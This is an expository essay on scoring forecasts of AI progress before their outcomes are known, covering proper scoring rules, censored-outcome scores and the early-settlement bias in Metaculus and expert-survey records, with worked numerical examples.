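# Judging forecasts of AI progress before their outcomes are fully known

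## What it means to judge a forecast before its outcome is known

Forecasts of AI progress are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, and when. They come from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, prediction markets, extrapolated trends and individuals who publish their own estimates. Many are for dates ten or thirty years away. People who set policy, spend research money or plan a company have to choose now which forecasters and methods to trust, so they need a way to rate forecasts when only a few of the outcomes are known.

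Suppose a forecaster says in 2022 that there is a 50% chance that, by the start of 2030, an AI system will complete unaided a software project that takes a professional programmer a month. In 2026 someone must rate her. Assume for now that everybody agrees no system has done this yet. Her forecast cannot yet be called right or wrong, because she gave even odds to a wait beyond 2030. The four years since 2022 still provide some evidence about her, but a rater can use it only if she said enough at the time.

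The rater needs a *date forecast*, a probability distribution over when the event will happen, rather than a single year and percentage. Forecasters usually write it as a cumulative curve F(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t. The curve never falls, and it levels off at 1, or lower if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen. "50% by 2030" gives only one point on the curve, F(2030) = 0.5, and two people who agree on that point can disagree about earlier dates. If one had F(2026) = 0.40 and the other had F(2026) = 0.05, and the event has not happened by the start of 2026, that counts against the first forecast far more than the second.

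### Scores for known outcomes

A rater with many settled yes-or-no forecasts can begin with *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gave 70% to each of 20 events, about 14 should have happened; if only 10 did, she was overconfident. A rater needs many forecasts to measure calibration, so can't judge it from the software forecast alone. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be nearly useless. Someone who knows that 30% of a tournament's questions end in "yes" can answer 30% to every question without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

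Averaging the scores of single forecasts avoids that weakness. The *Brier score* is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *log score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
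|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gave 0.1% to something that then happened gets a log score of 6.91, and one who gave it 0% gets an infinite score. For the early 2026 deadline alone, the person above who said 40% has a Brier score of 0.16, and the one who said 5% has a Brier score of 0.0025.

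For a whole date forecast the standard choice is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt,

where H(t) is 0 before the event happens and 1 from then on. At each possible deadline t the expression inside the integral is the Brier score of the claim "it will have happened by t", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of every deadline, a reading that *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) also gives.

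Suppose the forecaster's curve rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of 2022 to 1 at the start of 2038, which puts it at 25% in early 2026 and 50% in early 2030. Her CRPS is 1.33 years if the event comes at the start of 2030, 2.33 if it comes at the start of 2026 or 2034, and 5.33 if it comes at the very end of her range. If a forecaster names only a single date, the CRPS is the distance between that date and the event, so a forecast of "start of 2030" scores 4 if the event comes at the start of 2034. The log score depends only on the density at the moment of the event, so unlike the CRPS, it does not improve when more probability is placed close to the true date. Here the density is one sixteenth per year, which gives a log score of 2.77 wherever in the sixteen years the event lands.

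The integral is a problem for AI forecasts in particular, because a forecaster may reserve some probability, say 10%, for the event never happening. If the event does happen, her curve stays at least 0.1 below the outcome forever afterward, so the integral grows without limit. Whoever scores her must therefore fix a final deadline in advance.

### Why a score must be proper

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other forecast gives them a worse average score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that the Brier score is strictly proper. The CRPS is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

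A scoring rule that isn't proper can reward exaggeration. Suppose a tournament scores people by the absolute difference between p and y, with lower scores being better, and a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, it is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. She gains by exaggerating, and readers can learn from her answer only that she thinks the event is more likely than not. Under the Brier score, she expects 0.21 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the exaggerated one. More generally, if she believes q and states p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q because the second term doesn't depend on p. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) calls propriety critical for ranking forecasts, since a ranking based on an improper score partly measures how well forecasters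 exploited the scoring rule.

A proper score favors honest forecasters only on average, though, and a rater who judges forecasts early has seen only some of the outcomes. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a disaster with a 2% chance each year. Until the disaster happens, people who say 0% have the better record. If we apply the Brier score to this example, a forecaster who says 2% totals about 0.02 over 49 years without a disaster, while one who says 0% totals exactly zero. If the disaster strikes in year 50, the totals become 0.98 and 1.00, and the 2% forecaster has the lower, and so better, score. A rater who compared them in year 49 would have picked the wrong forecaster despite using a proper score.

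### Why old forecasts were so hard to score

Little is known about the accuracy of long-range forecasts, even though the mathematics for scoring them has existed since the Brier score of 1950 and the log score of 1952. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how forecasts made ten or more years ahead had fared. He looked for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts and commissioned another with a target of at least 400 forecasts, but found it hard to learn much of value from any of them.

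Imprecise wording was the first obstacle to judging these forecasts. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise. Other forecasts were clear enough, but the data to check them had been lost or never existed. For example, a 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but the sources gave figures only for other years.

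Most old forecasters also gave no probability, or wrote only "likely", which leaves no value of p for the formulas above. Without one, it is hard to judge how often they were right, because having half of your predictions come true is a good record if you claimed 50% confidence and a poor one if you claimed 90%.

Muehlhauser also usually couldn't compare the forecasts with a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation made at the same time, to see whether they had been difficult. Sempere cites a later result in which experts forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead and reached a Brier score of 0.07, which he calls not terrible. Without a baseline, that score could be better than he suggests or unremarkable. If the events happen 8% of the time, for example, a person who answers 8% to every question scores 0.074.

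Open Philanthropy points to further problems, including weak incentives for accuracy, study designs that could not show which factors made forecasts accurate, and doubts about whether old exercises resemble the forecasting its own staff do. The commissioned study also introduced errors by treating every forecast as a claim about timing. For example, in 1978 a forecaster predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was close. But the study checked when the share first reached about 55%, found that this was in 1985, and marked the forecast wrong.

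### Four ways in which a resolution falls short

Some of these defects are in the forecast and cannot be repaired later. For example, if nobody wrote down a probability in 1964, we cannot recover it now. Others are in the *resolution*, the official decision on the outcome of a forecasting question. A resolution can fall short in four ways, which need quite different remedies.

**The event has not happened yet.** The software case, as described so far, is an example. The rater knows only that the event comes after the *judging date*, the day on which the rater scores the forecasts. An outcome known only by a bound like this is a *censored outcome*. Waiting may resolve the problem. In the meantime, the rater can use scores designed for the part of the curve before the judging date, where the outcome is already known.

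**The question is unclear.** It may not be clear whether "unaided" allows a human to answer the system's questions halfway through, or whether the system must succeed once or nine times in ten. Neither waiting nor a better formula resolves this. Sempere reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different definitions of "human-level" AI in use. He adds that even computing operations per dollar depends on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. The remedy is to have clear *resolution criteria*, the written rules for what counts as each outcome, and suitable people to apply them. Open Philanthropy describes a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of nuclear reaction before 2019. Two named judges would decide, with a panel of three physicists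 in case they disagreed. This approach makes almost any vague question answerable, but forecasters must then predict how the judges will decide as well as what will happen.

**The question or its measure has changed.** A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, but one of the two sources available to check it counted only people aged 15 and over. This problem is more common with AI forecasts because many of them refer to benchmarks, standard sets of test problems that their makers correct, extend or replace. An evaluator can address it by finding out which version the forecaster had in mind, then measuring the outcome on that version or converting results from another.

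**Nobody can observe the outcome in time to use it.** If the question of whether AI permanently disempowers humanity is ever settled, a score will by then be of no use to anyone. Sempere notes two further problems. A forecaster who expects AI to bring unimaginable wealth has little reason to care about a prize that pays out in that world. A high estimate of some risk may also lead people to reduce it, and a question about the risk if nobody acts can never resolve once somebody has acted. The alternative is to score something other than the outcome, such as forecasts of earlier events that should correlate with it, or how well people predict the forecasts of another skilled group (reciprocal scoring).

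A single question can have several of these problems. Whoever scores the forecast has to settle what the question means and which version of it applies before using a formula for events that have not happened yet. Otherwise, the formula can give a precise score for the wrong event.

### An open problem since 2020

AI forecasting researchers recognised the problem early. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) drew up a research agenda with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, comment on a summary of everyone's answers and then rate the results. Of 32 people invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the ratings, on scales from 1 to 5. They rated the question of how effective long-term forecasting of AI progress can be at 4.10 for importance and 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility of any question. The question of how best to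 validate forecasts of AI progress got 4.62 for importance, the highest of any question, and 3.84 for feasibility, against an average of 3.35. Each of these figures is based on ratings from only eight or nine people, so the second decimal means little, but the gap between 2.13 and 3.84 is wide.

It is also a little odd, since validating forecasts is how one would learn whether long-term forecasting works. The probable explanation is that the validation question was worded to include a method, using "historical data/near-term progress", and both are already available. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether near-term progress can validate longer forecasts before they resolve. They also proposed modelling how accuracy depends on the method, the forecaster and the number of years ahead, which can begin before the longest forecasts resolve.

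*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still listed validation as a gap in April 2026. Language models largely drafted the review, and human researchers directed and checked it. It states that nobody can evaluate track records on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) because AGI has not arrived. That is somewhat too strong. Where people agree on what would count as arrival, each year without AGI is evidence against forecasts that it would have arrived by then, as with the two forecasters who differed over 2026. But the review is right that nobody yet knows which forecast date is closest to the actual one.

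Sarma and colleagues propose running frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, then giving more weight to the long-range views of people who do well in them. They call the second step an open problem. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a named test next year but badly calibrated on when machines will reach general intelligence.

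## Why the questions that settle first are a misleading sample

A rater who wants a track record today has to start with the questions that have already settled, and those differ systematically from the rest. A question such as "Will an AI system do X by 2030?" can settle as "yes" on any day before the deadline, but it can settle as "no" only at the deadline, unless the event becomes impossible sooner, for instance because the only company attempting it has closed. Halfway to the deadline, the settled questions are therefore mostly those where the event happened early, while the others are still open.

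Suppose a forecaster answers 100 such questions at the start of 2020, all with a deadline at the start of 2030, and gives each a 50% chance. Suppose 50 of the events happen, spread evenly over the ten years. By the start of 2024, 20 have happened. A rater who looks only at settled questions sees 20 forecasts of 50% and 20 yeses, and concludes that she badly underestimated progress. By the start of 2030, the other 30 events have happened and the remaining 50 questions have resolved no, so her forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

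Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated this with 100,000 independent events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each event at every date. Whenever he judged the forecasts before the last deadline had passed, they looked too low. He also gives the real example of the 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. In isolation that looks like a mistake, but the forecast runs to 2038, and nobody can yet count the areas that will go the whole period without one.

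Lehmann then took all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had settled on Metaculus as of August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of "yes", for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion could easily be larger in a collection of AI questions, because so many of those have distant deadlines. If 100 questions have reached their deadline, 40 of them with a "yes", and 10 of another 100 with years left have already settled as "yes", then 50 of the 110 settled questions are "yes". The rate rises from 40% to 45% even though nothing happened faster than expected.

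Lehmann's remedy is to drop every question whose deadline is still ahead, even if its answer is known. This removes the bias, but for questions about 2030 it means waiting until 2030. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls waiting for open questions to resolve the gold standard for testing a forecaster, but Lehmann prefers to collect the forecaster's probabilities for the full range of dates from the start. The forecaster in the example would then have given each event a 20% chance of happening by the start of 2024, exactly matching the 20 out of 100 that did.

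The same asymmetry affects forecasts of any record that can only rise, such as the best score on a benchmark. A forecast of the year-end record can prove too low at any point in the year, but too high only at the end. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. The one forecast he suspects was too optimistic, that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, was still open when he wrote.

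AI progress overtakes some forecasts very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. It asked for the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human needs. The median answers from experts, the public and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) were between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours that same April. His conclusion that most people expected slower progress may well be right, since some of the margins are enormous. But a simple count of "too slow" against "too fast" forecasts before the year ends will lean toward "too slow" even if the forecasters had no bias.

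### Lists of failed predictions lean the other way

Collections of predictions whose deadlines have passed often make it look as if forecasters expect events too soon. Suppose ten people each predict the year of the same event: 2022, 2024, 2026 and so on up to 2040. The event will happen in 2031, so five of them are too early and five too late. At the end of 2026, a critic who collects expired predictions finds three, all too early. The five people who named 2032 or later are just as wrong, but their dates have not yet passed.

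People also choose what to predict in public, and those who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect striking progress. Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata on the forum LessWrong and grades a collection of AI predictions every year, points out this selection effect. She graded eleven predictions about 2025 and judged nine of them false, mostly false or likely false. In eight of those nine, less happened than the forecaster predicted. One was a prediction that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The only prediction she marked as simply correct came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

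Lehmann's remedy of dropping questions with future deadlines does not help with Taylor's list. It suits a fixed set of questions to which forecasters give probabilities, but in Taylor's list each person picked both the event and the deadline. The early deadlines therefore come disproportionately from people who expected fast progress. To judge AI researchers or company leaders as a group, a rater would need forecasts of the same event from everyone in the group, including those who said 2040.

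### Counting how many events should have happened

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined the Metaculus community's record on AI questions. He gathered 259 questions, settled and unsettled, and took the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. This gave each question equal weight and avoided forecasts made late, when the answer is often obvious.

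Of these, 41 were about the date of an event, and 7 of the 41 had settled. Six of those seven events came earlier than the community's median date, and five came before the date by which the community had given them only a 25% chance of happening. Most of the 41 questions were about events expected far in the future, so almost any event that had already happened was bound to be early. The seven results are therefore weak evidence that AI was moving much faster than forecasters thought.

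Dillon therefore looked at all 41 and asked how many the community had expected to happen by then. In the notation used earlier, the expected count at judging date t is the sum of F(t) over every question, settled or not. He had only each forecast's quartiles, which narrow F(t) to a range. The table compares the sums of those ranges with his counts.

| Forecast chance of happening by mid-2021 | Questions | Expected events | Actual events |
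|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

Seven events happened, which is near the bottom of the range the forecasts implied. So the events that seemed to show surprisingly fast progress are, if anything, weak evidence that forecasters expected too much. The range is wide because 30 questions have forecasts known only to be below 25%, and Dillon suspected that some were below 1%. One of the five events with forecasts of 75% or more may have happened without anyone settling the question, and counting it would raise the number of events that happened in that row to three.

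The expected count checks whether a whole set of forecasts was too early or too late. Each forecaster still needs a separate score. Scoring only the events that have occurred would be worse than not scoring at all, because it would reward forecasters for making all their dates earlier.

Dillon's other test used 41 settled yes-or-no questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. The community's forecasts implied about 17.5 yeses, but there were only 11. If the forecast probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5%. Most of these questions ran for only a few months and all ran for less than a year, so early settlement could have distorted the sample only slightly. Any distortion would have added yeses, so it can't explain why there were fewer than forecast.

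The weak point is the assumption that the questions are independent, as Dillon acknowledges. A breakthrough can settle many AI questions as "yes" at once, and a slow year can leave many of them all as "no". For independent questions, the variance of the count is the sum of p(1 − p), which is about 8.3 here. The standard deviation is therefore 2.9, and a shortfall of 6.5 is large. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 and the standard deviation becomes about 6.5. A count of 11 or fewer would then occur roughly one time in six. The result also depends on whose forecasts are used. With forecasts at the 25th percentile of the forecasters, the expected count falls to 13.65, and Dillon's probability rises from 2.5% to 25%.

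The community's Brier score on these questions would not have revealed any of this. It was 0.203, almost exactly what the community would have expected if it were perfectly calibrated. Someone who knew in advance that 27% of the questions would resolve "yes", and answered 27% every time, would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community.

Dillon found a different fault in the forecasts on 16 settled questions that asked for a number. Eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower, so the forecasts did not lean either way. But only two results fell between the community's 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have been. Both were for questions about how many papers would appear on a topic in a year, which is fairly easy to extrapolate. On the rest, the forecasters seem to have been overconfident. Some of the misses had little to do with AI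 research, such as one where bitcoin mining had driven up the price of graphics processors.

Many questions had passed their deadlines without anyone settling them. The person who wrote many of them told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 within weeks, but 18 months later he had not. Dillon based his conclusions on 64 settled questions, so another 40 could have changed them, and nobody knows in which direction. Settling a question as "yes" is easy when the success is famous, but settling one as "no" requires someone to search and confirm that nothing happened. If that is why the 40 were neglected, they would contain a larger share of noes than the settled questions.

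### What Metaculus's settled AI questions showed in 2023

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis in reply to a claim that its AI forecasts were near chance. The claim was based on a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions, close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. Over all 64 settled yes-or-no AI questions, the community scored 0.207, and a forecast weighted toward people with good records scored 0.182. On 88 questions about numbers and dates, rescaled so that each range ran from 0 to 1, the community's CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat distribution.

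Metaculus ran a simulation in which each community forecast was exactly the true probability, and the score still came out worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to establish whether the community was well or badly calibrated. A constant forecast of 50% is also an easy baseline to beat when most questions resolve "no".

All these figures come only from settled questions, and Metaculus does not describe removing those that settled before their deadlines. Metaculus acknowledges that the set included questions about laws, company funding and export bans as well as questions about what AI systems could do, and that a good record across all of them does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

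Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for bias in the forecasts from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had settled unambiguously. For each of these questions, Prieto found where the true value fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, these positions should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Across all these questions, he could not rule out an even spread.

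However, that result came from two opposite errors. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Prieto says this pattern would fit a world where AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag, but he doubts the measures can support that reading. One of the computing questions covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and do little AI work. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

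Most of Prieto's questions asked for a value on a fixed date, so questions resolving early as "yes" could not have distorted his sample much. It was unrepresentative because most of the forecasts came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a period that he says felt qualitatively different from mid-2023. The remaining 42 questions were either ambiguous or not yet resolved. Settled questions always come from the earlier part of the period that a set of forecasts covers, so a bias measured on them may not carry over to later questions if the pace of progress changes.

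A survey can avoid favouring questions that settle early by asking everyone to predict values for the same date. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports on such a survey. The median forecast for RE-Bench, a test of open-ended machine learning problems, was 1.1, slightly below the result of 1.13. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the median forecast was 88%, rather higher than the result of 80.9%. Both results became known on the same schedule.

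### Scoring the 2016 survey of AI researchers

The best-known older set of AI forecasts comes from a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies expert opinion on AI. The group asked researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. For each one, the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

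Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He compared what laboratories had publicly achieved with the forecasts for 5.5 years, allowing a year for the "within a year" clause. He judged that 10 milestones had been reached (90% range 7 to 15) and 22 had not, while the experts had expected about 9 to be reached. Because he graded all 32 on the same date, including those that had not happened, the comparison already includes the expected-count correction.

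His Brier score for the experts was 0.21. To calculate it, he needed a probability at 5.5 years for each milestone. The experts had rarely stated one, so he rounded down to the last probability level their forecasts had reached by then. He could instead have drawn straight lines between the stated points. The two methods can give very different probabilities for a single milestone.

| Milestone | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Reached? | Rounded: probability, squared error | Interpolated: probability, squared error |
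|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | No | 50%, 0.25 | 80%, 0.64 |
| Write simple Python programs | 3, 10, 20 | Yes | 10%, 0.81 | 24.3%, 0.57 |

Rounding hides most of the experts' mistake about Angry Birds, because they were close to certain that AI would have won by then. On Python, it makes them look worse than they were. Over all 32 milestones the errors from rounding nearly cancel, although Levermore thought rounding penalised the experts unfairly. Interpolation gives a Brier score of 0.216, and rounding gives 0.213.

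Rounding matters far more when judging bias. The rounded probabilities add up to only 6.8 expected milestones. Since 10 were reached, that would suggest the experts were too cautious, but the interpolated probabilities add up to 9.2. Levermore avoided this problem by estimating the expected number by eye, separately from his Brier calculation.

He also tested whether earlier or later dates would have done better, by dividing or multiplying all the experts' waiting times by 1.2 and by 1.5. The right-hand column below shows the same test with interpolated probabilities. It uses his judgments of what had been reached and holds each forecast at 90% after the last stated year.

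| Change to all dates | Brier score, Levermore | Brier score, interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.231 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.218 |
| As the experts stated | 0.21 | 0.216 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.246 |

(Levermore gives both 0.26 and 0.27 for the first row in different places.) The experts' own dates score best in both columns, but his figures make the advantage look much clearer than it was. Consider a milestone with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at five. Multiplying both times by 1.2 moves the 50% point to six years, just past the cutoff, so the rounded probability drops from 50% to 10%, while the interpolated probability falls only from 54% to 42%. With interpolation, making every date 20% later changes the overall score by about 0.002, far too little to show that the experts had the pace right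 to within 20%. The evidence against dates 1.5 times sooner is somewhat stronger.

A single judgment about one milestone can outweigh these differences. Levermore first reported a score of 0.19, then raised it to 0.21 after changing his mind about two milestones. The whole change came from one of them, an AI explaining its own moves in a game, which had a rounded forecast of 10%. The other, winning at StarCraft, had a rounded forecast of 50%, so it contributes 0.25 whichever way he grades it.

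He found some evidence that the experts also knew which milestones would come sooner. When he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, though he did this only once. But Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), looked at a 2022 repeat of the survey and found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which those experts expected the milestones and the order in which AI reached them.

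Alexander also reports that nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 experts had forecast and none came later. None could have been late by the time he wrote, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. Stronger evidence against the experts is that eight of the nine came before the date by which they had given even a 10% chance. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out, which leaves six surprises among 29 milestones. If the experts had given each of the 29 a 10% chance of arriving that soon, we would expect about three. But five of the six came from ChatGPT, so the six are closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones.

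The 2016 survey's ten-year forecasts came due in 2026, and they cover much more of the list. The experts gave 28 of the 32 milestones a 50% date within ten years, and interpolation gives an expected total of about 18 reached by the ten-year mark. The survey also asked directly for the chance of each milestone within ten years, so a grader could now score those answers too. Levermore's one-year allowance would push the final grading to 2027. He wrote in 2023 that he would probably update his scoring in a year, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no newer scoring of the full list. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the fourth round of the survey series, with answers from December 2024, came out in September 2026.

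## Scoring a date forecast while the event has not happened

A rater can score each forecaster separately on the deadlines that have passed by the judging date, because a date forecast implies a probability that the event will happen by each possible deadline. If the event has not happened by the start of 2026, the answer is "no" for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 deadlines, and only later ones remain open.

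### Stopping the sum at the judging date

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, set out two scores that use only the settled deadlines. The first is the *threshold-weighted CRPS*. The ordinary CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all deadlines, and this version stops adding at the judging date. If c is the time from the forecast to the judging date, then

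twCRPS = ∫₀ᶜ (F(t) − H(t))² dt,

where H(t) is again 0 before the event and 1 from then on. While the event has not happened, H is 0 throughout and the score is the integral of F(t)². If the event happened at time T, the score is the integral of F(t)² up to T plus the integral of (1 − F(t))² from T to c.

The second is the *censored log score*, which takes one of two forms:

- −ln f(T) if the event happened at time T, before the judging date, where f is the density of the forecast;
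- −ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not happened yet.

The second form is the ordinary log score for the yes-or-no question "Will the event come after the judging date?" Metaculus uses the same method for questions that ask for a date within a fixed range. According to its *Scores FAQ*, if the date falls beyond the end of the range, the forecaster's score depends only on the total probability she placed there.

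The forecaster's curve rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of 2022 to 1 at the start of 2038. If the event has not happened by the start of 2026, her threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.08 years and her censored log score is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. If it happened at the start of 2024, by which time she had given it only a 12.5% chance of happening, the scores are 1.33 years and 2.77 respectively.

Both scores are proper for the part of the forecast that the rater can check. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over a list of deadlines. A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score at each deadline by stating what she believes, so she also gets her best expected total that way, provided the rater fixed the list in advance. For the log score, the rater merges all the dates after c into a single outcome, "not yet", and applies the ordinary log score to the resulting set of outcomes. Rindt, Hu and colleagues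 (2021) prove that this is proper in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*.

Neither score depends on what a forecaster says about dates after the judging date, c, so any curve that matches her beliefs up to c gives her the best average score.

Levermore's grading of the 2016 survey of AI researchers was a version of this method with only one deadline. Levermore notes that when the experts gave a milestone a 10% chance at three years, he checked only whether it had happened by the end of his period, not whether it had happened by year three. A single deadline ignores the probabilities a forecaster gave for earlier dates. For the Angry Birds milestone, the experts' interpolated curve had reached 80% by 5.5 years. Suppose a rival's curve had stayed at 10% until year five and then risen to 80% over the next six months. AI had still not won by then, so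 both forecasts have a Brier score of 0.64 for the final deadline. But the experts' threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.86 years and the rival's is 0.16, because the rival correctly gave the milestone a low probability for the first five years.

### An example with two forecasters

Suppose A and B both forecast when an AI system will first reach some milestone. Their cumulative probabilities at the end of each year are as follows.

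| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% |

A rater judges forecasts A and B at the end of year 4. With one deadline a year, the threshold-weighted CRPS becomes a sum of four Brier scores. The log score uses the forecast probability for the year the event happened. For years 1 to 4, these probabilities are 5%, 5%, 10% and 10% in A, and 20%, 20%, 20% and 15% in B.

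| Event happens in | Brier sum, A | Brier sum, B | Log score, A | Log score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.84 | 1.22 | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Year 2 | 1.94 | 0.62 | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Year 3 | 1.14 | 0.42 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Year 4 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| Not by the end of year 4 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 1.39 |

If the event has not happened, B's sum is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.75² = 1.12, and A does much better on both scores. If the event happens in year 3, B does better on both.

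The table also illustrates that forecasters get better expected scores by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes A's numbers expects a Brier sum of 0.51 if she states them and 0.98 if she states B's. Her expected log scores are 1.01 and 1.48, respectively.

If the event comes in year 4, the Brier sum favors A and the log score favors B. B does much better at the last deadline, with a Brier score of 0.06 against A's 0.49, but its scores for the first three deadlines add up to 0.56 against A's 0.05. The log score depends only on the probability of what happened, and B gave year 4 a probability of 15% against A's 10%. The log score still penalizes B for expecting the event sooner, because B gave only a 40% chance of getting through three years without the event, while A gave 80%. But if the event had not happened by then, B's forecast implied a 37.5% chance of it in the fourth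 year, three times A's 12.5%. Multiplying each forecast's two probabilities gives 15% for B and 10% for A.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) calls a score *local* if it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and notes that the log score is essentially the only proper local score for continuous quantities. The paper prefers local scores, partly because it seems odd for a score to depend on the probabilities given to things that did not happen. The usual reply is that the log score punishes confident mistakes too harshly. In *Countdown Regression* (2018), Avati, Duan and colleagues argue that statistical models trained on the log score learn to give overly wide ranges.

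The Brier sum is also more practical for AI forecasts because it needs only cumulative probabilities, which surveys collect. The log score needs a density, which someone who has only a 10%, a 50% and a 90% date must invent. A forecaster can also get an infinitely bad log score if she assigns zero density to the time when the event happens. Metaculus prevents this by adding a small uniform density to every forecast. A rater should choose the score before she knows the outcome, since in a case like year 4 her choice could otherwise decide which forecaster wins.

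### Two repairs that fail

Avati and colleagues adapted the CRPS to handle patients who were still alive when a study ended. If the event has not happened, their *survival-CRPS* is the integral of F(t)² up to the judging date, as in the threshold-weighted CRPS. If the event has happened, it is the full CRPS, including all the deadlines after the judging date. Rindt and colleagues showed that this score is not proper, though Avati and colleagues had believed it was.

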